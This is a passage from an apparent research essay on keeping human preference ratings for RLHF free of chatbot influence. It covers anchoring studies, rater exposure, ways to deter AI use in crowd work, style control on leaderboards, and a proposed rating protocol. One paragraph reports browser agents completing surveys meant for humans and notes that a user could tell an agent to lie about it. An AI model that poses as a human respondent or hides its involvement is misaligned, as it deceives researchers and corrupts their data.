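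It matters whether the developer trains on the answer a person gives before seeing the AI's recommendation or the one they give after, because the AI influences the second. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI recommendation. In their final estimates, they gave only slightly more weight to their own first judgement than to the AI's. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people made a forecast and then saw recommendations from two AI systems. In their final forecasts, they gave a weight of 0.35 to their own first forecast, 0.37 to one system's recommendation and 0.28 to the other's.

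Those final forecasts are worth keeping because they were more accurate on average, but they share the advice's errors. Suppose everyone sees the same two recommendations, and the recommendations and people's first forecasts all have independent errors of about the same size. The average final forecast is only about as accurate as the average of five people's first forecasts, no matter how many people take part. A developer who saves people's answers from before and after the advice can use the revised answers for facts and the first answers for everything else.

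The annotators for *PrivacyAlign* made their first choice before seeing AI advice but after reading both actions, so the answers themselves could still influence them. To avoid that, raters would have to write down what they expect from a good answer after reading only the prompt. For example, before reading an essay on rent control to judge whether it is balanced, a rater could list the arguments that a balanced essay should contain.

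Such lists are hard to write in advance. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), participants needed criteria to grade a model's outputs, but they worked out many of them by grading. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," one of them said. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also found that people's criteria changed as they evaluated outputs, and left open whether they were refining their criteria or just responding to the outputs in front of them. To find out, a developer could show AI answers to some raters and only human-written answers to others. If both groups add "covers the effect on new building" to their lists, that criterion probably comes from the subject. If only the raters who read AI answers add "ends with a summary", that criterion probably comes from the AI answers.

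Developers can also collect people's reasons after they make a choice. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) used a program to state what could be inferred from each choice, for example that someone likes highly emotional films. Participants could then confirm, remove or change the inference. In experiments with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films, their corrections helped predict choices the program had not been given.

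But people can't reliably report the reasons for their choices. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, secretly swapped participants' recorded preferences between texts, and 91% of the swaps went unnoticed. People who miss such a swap may also accept a plausible suggested reason that had nothing to do with their choice. Reasons that raters type before seeing any suggestion are safer, though they take longer to collect.

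Asking raters to judge the same answers again a few weeks later can catch verdicts that depended on a bad day or a tiring shift. It is worse at catching persuasion, because raters have to reread the answers, and a persuasive answer can sway them again. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that working conditions could systematically distort preference data, and presents this as a plausible claim for others to test.

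Developers should be careful about dropping raters who change their minds. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in two RLHF datasets, excluding the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Removing annotators who only added random noise should have changed far fewer verdicts. These annotators leaned in a particular direction, so excluding them also changes whose views the model learns.

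### Choosing raters by exposure

The most direct protection against acquired tastes is to hire people who have barely used chatbots. A small number could be enough. Suppose exposure has moved the share of raters who choose bullet points by 3 percentage points. An estimate of the unexposed preference based on exposed raters would then be off by 3 points, even with an unlimited number of them. About 280 independent judgements from unexposed people would have a typical error of the same size, and more judgements would reduce it.

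This assumes that unexposed people have the tastes everyone else would have had without chatbots, which is doubtful. People who never use a chatbot still read AI-written text. They are also an unusual group in many countries, since OpenAI reports more than a billion weekly users for ChatGPT alone. They are probably older, and some avoid AI on principle. If these differences also shift their choices by 3 points, the small panel loses its advantage.

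Raters with little exposure to AI may also judge worse. Someone new to chatbots may not know that a model can invent a convincing citation, while a regular user has learned to check. But enthusiasm for AI can make people less careful. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators corrected AI-generated labels for tables of emissions. Those who liked AI less were more accurate, mainly because they left fewer of the AI's mistakes in place. Extra pay for the best performers made no meaningful difference. Liking AI isn't the same as using it, so this is only indirect evidence about low-exposure raters.

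Domain experts are easier to find than people without exposure, and they often know what they want from an answer. When Chakrabarty and colleagues compared passages by fine-tuned models and human writers, agreement about quality was 0.67 among experts and 0.12 among general readers, where 1 is perfect agreement. But experts who share a standard can still be swayed by a model's suggestions. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that suggestions anchored crowd workers on subjective labels, and left open whether experts would resist them. The pathologists gave an AI almost as much weight as their own judgment, which suggests that experts might not. Experts may also use chatbots every day at work.

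Rotating raters limits how long each of them reads one model's output. A rater could spend two weeks on comparisons and then two weeks on other work. The case for rotation is mostly theoretical, and moving a rater to a competitor's model would achieve little if both models write alike. With little extra work, the developer can also check whether rating is changing raters' taste by having each rater judge the same ten pairs at the start and end of every stint.

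All of these methods need a record of each rater's exposure to AI, and an optional questionnaire won't provide a good one. In *Bias in the Loop*, more than half of the annotators skipped the survey about their attitudes, and those who skipped it were about as accurate as the people who liked AI most. Answering questions about chatbot use should therefore be a condition of the job, and pay shouldn't depend on the answers. Even then, the record will contain errors, because people forget and some have a reason to lie.

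### Keeping chatbots out of the rating session

Stopping raters from copying a chatbot's verdict seems easier than undoing years of exposure to AI outputs. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, tested two approaches with 720 people on Prolific who summarised medical abstracts. The researchers asked some participants to use their own words or, more directly, not to use a language model. They also made copying harder for some participants by showing the abstract as an image or disabling copy and paste. They then used a classifier to estimate how many summaries came from a model.

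| Request | No obstacle | Abstract as an image | No copy and paste |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Asking people directly not to use a model and making it harder to use one together cut estimated use by almost half, to 16%. That is still a lot for a developer who thinks it is buying human judgements. Asking people afterwards would have missed most of the remaining use, since only 11 of the 31 people whom the strictest checks identified as using a model admitted it.

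Prevention also had drawbacks. Among summaries that the classifier judged to be human, those from people who got the direct request kept 6.2% less of the essential vocabulary. This may be because the request discouraged people, or because the classifier missed some model-written summaries in the other groups. Model-written summaries tended to keep more of these words. Disabling copy and paste also removes one of the best signs of model use. In an earlier study by the same team, the classifier flagged 55% of summaries where the worker had copied text and 9% of the others.

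Later results depend heavily on the platform that supplies the raters. When Xu and Malkin asked 50 people on Prolific not to use AI, suspected use fell from 8% to zero, although the groups were so small that the drop could be chance. On MTurk they disabled copy and paste, and at least 27.5% of participants still seemed to use a model. Useless answers replaced some of the copying, with 29% of participants giving replies such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policy. Xu and Malkin recommend leaving copy and paste enabled and recording its use.

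In the survey, the most useful signs of model use were copying a passage of the survey and pasting in at least ten words from elsewhere, or pasting text into every open question. Fast completion was not a useful sign, since suspected model users took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for the others. Two odd questions also helped. When asked for the shape of a red ball, 80% of suspected model users wrote "sphere" or "spherical", while most other people wrote "round" or "circle".

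In February 2026, Xu and Malkin also tested browser agents, which can fill in a whole survey without anyone copying text. When the survey asked for people's own answers without AI, Claude's agent refused in all 30 attempts and Perplexity's completed 7 of 30. Gemini's agent refused every version of the survey. Across all versions, the agents completed 63 surveys and disclosed in 61 of them that AI had filled them in. Asking people not to use AI and asking directly whether they did therefore currently catches many agents, but a user could tell an agent to lie, and the agent's next version may behave differently. Figures for copying alone can also overstate AI use. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports that 45% of participants in one Prolific study copied or pasted something, but some of them may have been looking up a word.

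Most of these signs depend on typed text, but a rater who compares two answers only clicks. A developer can ask for a short reason with each choice, which gives the monitoring software something to record. The software still can't detect a rater who reads a verdict on a phone and types a reason by hand. Supervised rooms or locked-down browsers would prevent more of this, but they cost more and exclude some people.

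Checking raters' written reasons for a machine-like style is riskier. Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed researchers, and of the 44 who had noticed model-written answers, 64% had relied partly on an AI-like style to identify them. A person who has picked up that style from chatbots would look just as suspicious. Excluding such people might make a panel less exposed to AI, but the developer would be accusing honest raters of cheating and wrongly counting their answers as copied.

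Merely having access to a chatbot can also affect raters. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time. Having the option to ask an AI almost eliminated this, even without unsolicited advice. Advice also nearly doubled people's confidence. When raters compare answers for preference data, they should say when they can't tell which is better, because a forced guess is recorded as an ordinary label. These effects are a reason to keep the chatbot closed even for raters who intend to use it only occasionally.

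Some developers write rules about annotators' use of language models. The appendix to *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), from a company that publishes reward models, says that its guideline for human annotators contained sentences on this, which the company removed when it gave the same guideline to AI judges. We can't tell from a rule how many annotators followed it. Buyers of preference data would need to ask the supplier for that number, along with any records of raters' exposure to AI output.

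Ordinary quality checks may not reveal copied labels. In Wu's tests, corrupting between a sixth and a third of the labels halved the reward signal but hardly changed the reward model's standard accuracy score.

### Training raters is also an influence

Developers teach raters what to look for, and this can change the raters' choices as much as a chatbot does. A learning algorithm has to assume some rule by which people turn what they value into choices. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) deliberately tried to make people follow the rule that the algorithm assumes.

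Partial return and regret are two rules for predicting which of two courses of events people will prefer. Under partial return, people prefer the one that brought more reward. Under regret, they prefer the one with better decisions. If two people buy lottery tickets and only one wins, partial return favours the winner, while regret counts buying the ticket as a mistake in both cases.

Participants learned a simple delivery game in which a vehicle loses a point for every move, gains one for a coin and earns 50 for reaching its destination. They then chose between pairs of short routes. First, groups of about 40 people saw each route's score under one of the rules, and their choices moved clearly towards that rule. Next, groups of ten learned to calculate the scores themselves, and their choices also moved towards the rule they had learned.

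The training carried over only partly to a new game with a spaceship. People who had learned partial return still followed it, but those who had learned regret chose much like the control group. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the harder calculation tired them out. Changing only the question from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices slightly towards partial return.

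The groups were small, the task was artificial, and training people didn't always help the algorithm. After people learned partial return in the first game, the reward functions inferred from their choices led to worse behaviour than those from the control group. The important result for independence is that a few lessons, or sometimes one reworded question, can change people's choices even when what they are supposed to value stays fixed.

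Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they want to change how people express their values without changing the values themselves. They can check this in the game because they told every participant what each move was worth. But nobody knows the true scores for two explanations of the First World War, so the same check can't show whether a guideline like "prefer answers that are easy to scan" helps a history teacher express what she already values or gives her a new taste for bullet points.

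A rater trained with a guideline can still be independent under the strict definition, which concerns only exposure to models. But if a chatbot drafted the guideline or supplied all of its examples of good answers, the training counts as exposure. Developers could test how much their instructions matter by randomly splitting the panel in half and giving each half a differently worded guideline.

### Separating style from substance

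If raters' taste in style is suspect, a developer can have them compare answers that share the same style. Bharadwaj and colleagues did the reverse to test reward models, rewriting answers to change one feature while keeping the content roughly constant. The same method could put two answers with different content into one format before anyone judges them. But models often change the meaning of what they edit, and a model that rewrites both answers adds its own style to each. Human editors avoid the second problem but are slow and expensive.

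Statistical style control leaves the answers alone and adjusts the results. Arena, the voting site formerly called Chatbot Arena, introduced it in 2024, and according to *RSI Arena* (2026) it has been the default view of the site's leaderboard since May 2025. It adds a term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma \cdot (z_A - z_B)\big)$$

Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the strengths of the two models, $z_A$ and $z_B$ describe the style of their answers, and $\gamma$ is the weight voters give to style. The style features are usually an answer's length and how many headings, lists and bold passages it contains. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) describes the aim as estimating what people would prefer if every model wrote in the same style.

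Suppose model A wins 60% of its votes against model B, a gap of about 0.41 in the formula, or 70 points on the leaderboard's scale. A's answers are also longer, and based on all the votes, this difference in length appears to account for 0.25 of the gap. That leaves 0.16, so if the two wrote at the same length, A would win only 54% of votes and lead by 27 points.

When Arena introduced the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. The weight people give to length varies, though. *RSI Arena* estimated it at 0.17 in one round of voting and 0.39 in another, compared with Arena's 0.25 in 2024. The margins of error for *RSI Arena*'s two estimates overlap, so the difference between them could be chance.

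Style control also removes credit for style that helps the reader. The program estimates $\gamma$ by checking whether longer answers win more often, given which models wrote them. Longer answers may win because voters have grown used to length, but some win because they include a warning or a worked example that the shorter answer lacks. $\gamma$ combines both effects, so when the program subtracts it, an answer that uses three extra sentences to explain why honey is dangerous for a baby loses as much credit as one that uses them to praise the question. Headings, too, can be decoration or can help a reader find the dose of a medicine.

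Controlling for more features both reduces this problem and worsens it, since a program that controlled for every visible feature of a text would have nothing left to rate. Arena's *sentiment control* added controls for the number of emojis and how positive an answer sounds. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and Li (2025) caution that the analysis is observational and that a positive tone may go together with better answers.

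Keeping feedback independent of the model requires a smaller correction than style control makes. Suppose raters without exposure to AI outputs would choose responses with headings 55% of the time, and exposure has raised this to 60%. Style control removes the whole preference, as if headings had no value, but independent feedback would keep the original 55%. The randomised exposure experiment would measure how much exposure added, which is the amount a developer needs to remove.

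### Outcomes and old judgements

Some disagreements can be settled without a rater. If a user asks for code that sorts a list, a program can run the code and check the result, and whether the code works doesn't depend on how much AI output people have seen.

*EverydayBench* (2026) extends this to ordinary tasks by splitting each one into criteria. At least three people agree on the criteria, including those a user would expect without mentioning, such as advice about winter for someone moving from Florida to Minnesota. Direct tests check some criteria, such as whether the arithmetic is correct and the parts of a plan are consistent. Claims about the current state of the world are checked against the web pages the agent cites. Only the remaining criteria, such as whether a recommendation weighs the user's priorities sensibly, need a judgement of quality.

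This leaves far fewer decisions for taste to influence, but people still choose the criteria. If chatbots have led them to expect a table in every travel plan, they may write a test that checks for one. A cited web page may also be machine-written, in which case one model's claim can be used to confirm another's.

Advice is harder to check. A developer could ask users a month later whether a suggested exercise helped their back, but backs often get better anyway, and users who liked the chatbot may be more likely to credit it. Randomly assigning each user one of two answers would account for backs that get better anyway. Measuring something other than opinion, such as how far people can bend, would reduce the bias from liking the chatbot. These checks are slow, so they suit a sample of important questions better than millions of comparisons.

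Later chatbots can't have influenced judgements made before 2022. Researchers already use old text for this reason. For *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026) searched for posts from before 2020 to avoid AI influence. Dates are more reliable than readers' guesses, since the 214 people in their experiment were right only 49% of the time about whether AI had altered a post.

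Developers can also use old judgements, such as votes on question-and-answer sites and the first preference datasets, as reference data that stays fixed while raters' tastes change. But these judgements compare old answers, so developers can't use them to decide which of two current answers about a new tax rule is better. Raters in 2021 also had biases. OpenAI's 40 contractors had their own habits, and votes on a public site often go to whoever answers first.

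Older preference data may be most useful as a baseline. A developer can show today's raters the same pairs and see where their choices differ from the original ones. A difference would not prove that chatbots changed people's preferences, since the raters are different people and language changes for other reasons, but finding no difference would be reassuring.

### A protocol for 1,000 comparisons

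A developer could combine these methods at modest cost. Suppose it wants people to compare answers to school-level questions about history and science. The numbers below are a proposal, and nobody has tested the whole protocol.

The set has four parts:

| Pairs | Content | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | Answers from current models | Training |
| 200 | One answer in two styles: headings with bullet points, and connected paragraphs | Measuring taste in style |
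| 100 | Answers that differ in one fact, which an editor has checked in a textbook | Measuring accuracy |
| 100 | Answers from a public site, with readers' votes from before 2022 | Comparing past and present taste |

People write the two versions of each style pair, and a second editor checks that both state the same facts. For the old pairs, the developer picks answers that appeared at about the same time, because an older answer has had longer to collect votes.

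The panel has 150 raters: 50 who use chatbots at most once a month and have never rated one, 50 history or science teachers, and 50 people who use chatbots every day. Each judges 40 pairs, so every pair gets two judgements from each group, or 6,000 in total. The work then goes as follows:

1. Several weeks beforehand, candidates fill in a general survey about their reading and media habits, which includes the questions about chatbots. Mixing the questions makes the purpose less obvious.
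2. Raters agree not to use AI. The software records copying, pasting and switching between windows, and the consent form says so. Fifteen raters work in a supervised room, to show how far unsupervised work differs.
3. A rater reads the question alone and writes up to 50 words on what a good answer must contain.
4. Both answers appear without names and in random order. The rater chooses one or selects "can't tell", then types a reason. The software locks this record.
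5. The rater may now look up facts and revise the choice. The software saves the revision separately, together with any new criteria.
6. Four weeks later, each rater judges four of the same pairs again with the order reversed.
7. At the end, raters say whether they used AI and whether they recognised any model's style.

The repeats bring the total to 6,600 judgements. At Lambert's price of $1 to $10 per comparison, they would cost $6,600 to $66,000, probably closer to the higher figure because the raters also have to write.

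For each rater, the developer records:

- which chatbots they use, how often, since when, and whether for reading, writing or both
- earlier rating work, including which models and for how many weeks
- how much of their work or study involves AI-written text
- age, education, first language and attitude to AI
- the time of day, hours already worked, rate of pay and version of the instructions for each session

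The analysis uses the locked first choices for style and general quality, and the revised choices for facts. The 200 style pairs have the same content in both versions, so only style should affect the choice:

$$P(\text{bullet points}) = \sigma(\gamma + \delta e)$$

Here $e$ is 0 for a low-exposure rater and 1 for a daily user, $\gamma$ is low-exposure raters' taste for bullet points, and $\delta$ is the extra taste that goes with daily use. If low-exposure raters choose bullet points 52% of the time and daily users 60%, $\gamma$ is 0.08 and $\delta$ is about 0.33. When the developer trains on daily users' choices from the 600 current pairs, it can correct for $\delta$ and leave $\gamma$ in place, whereas ordinary style control would remove both.

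The 100 factual pairs show whether the least exposed raters are worse at judging accuracy. If they pick the correct answer 70% of the time and teachers pick it 90% of the time, the developer can rely on teachers for accuracy and use the least exposed raters only to estimate taste.

A set of this size can detect only large differences in taste. Each group makes 400 choices on the style pairs, eight per person. If choices by the same person have a correlation of 0.05, the difference between two groups has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. The example of 52% against 60% would be barely distinguishable from chance, and a shift of 2 or 3 points, which training could still amplify, would be too small to detect. To detect a shift that small, the developer would need thousands more style judgements from many more people, but the other parts of the set could stay the same size.

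Even a much larger set would still depend partly on the model. People chose how much to use chatbots, so $\delta$ may partly reflect age or occupation. The low-exposure raters have still read AI-written text, often without knowing it. A persuasive answer can still sway a rater who wrote down good criteria beforehand, and a rater at home can still consult a phone. Chatbots may also have shaped the tastes of the editors and textbook checkers. Low-exposure raters will be harder to recruit each year, so the developer should carefully save their judgements, which may be impossible to replace later.
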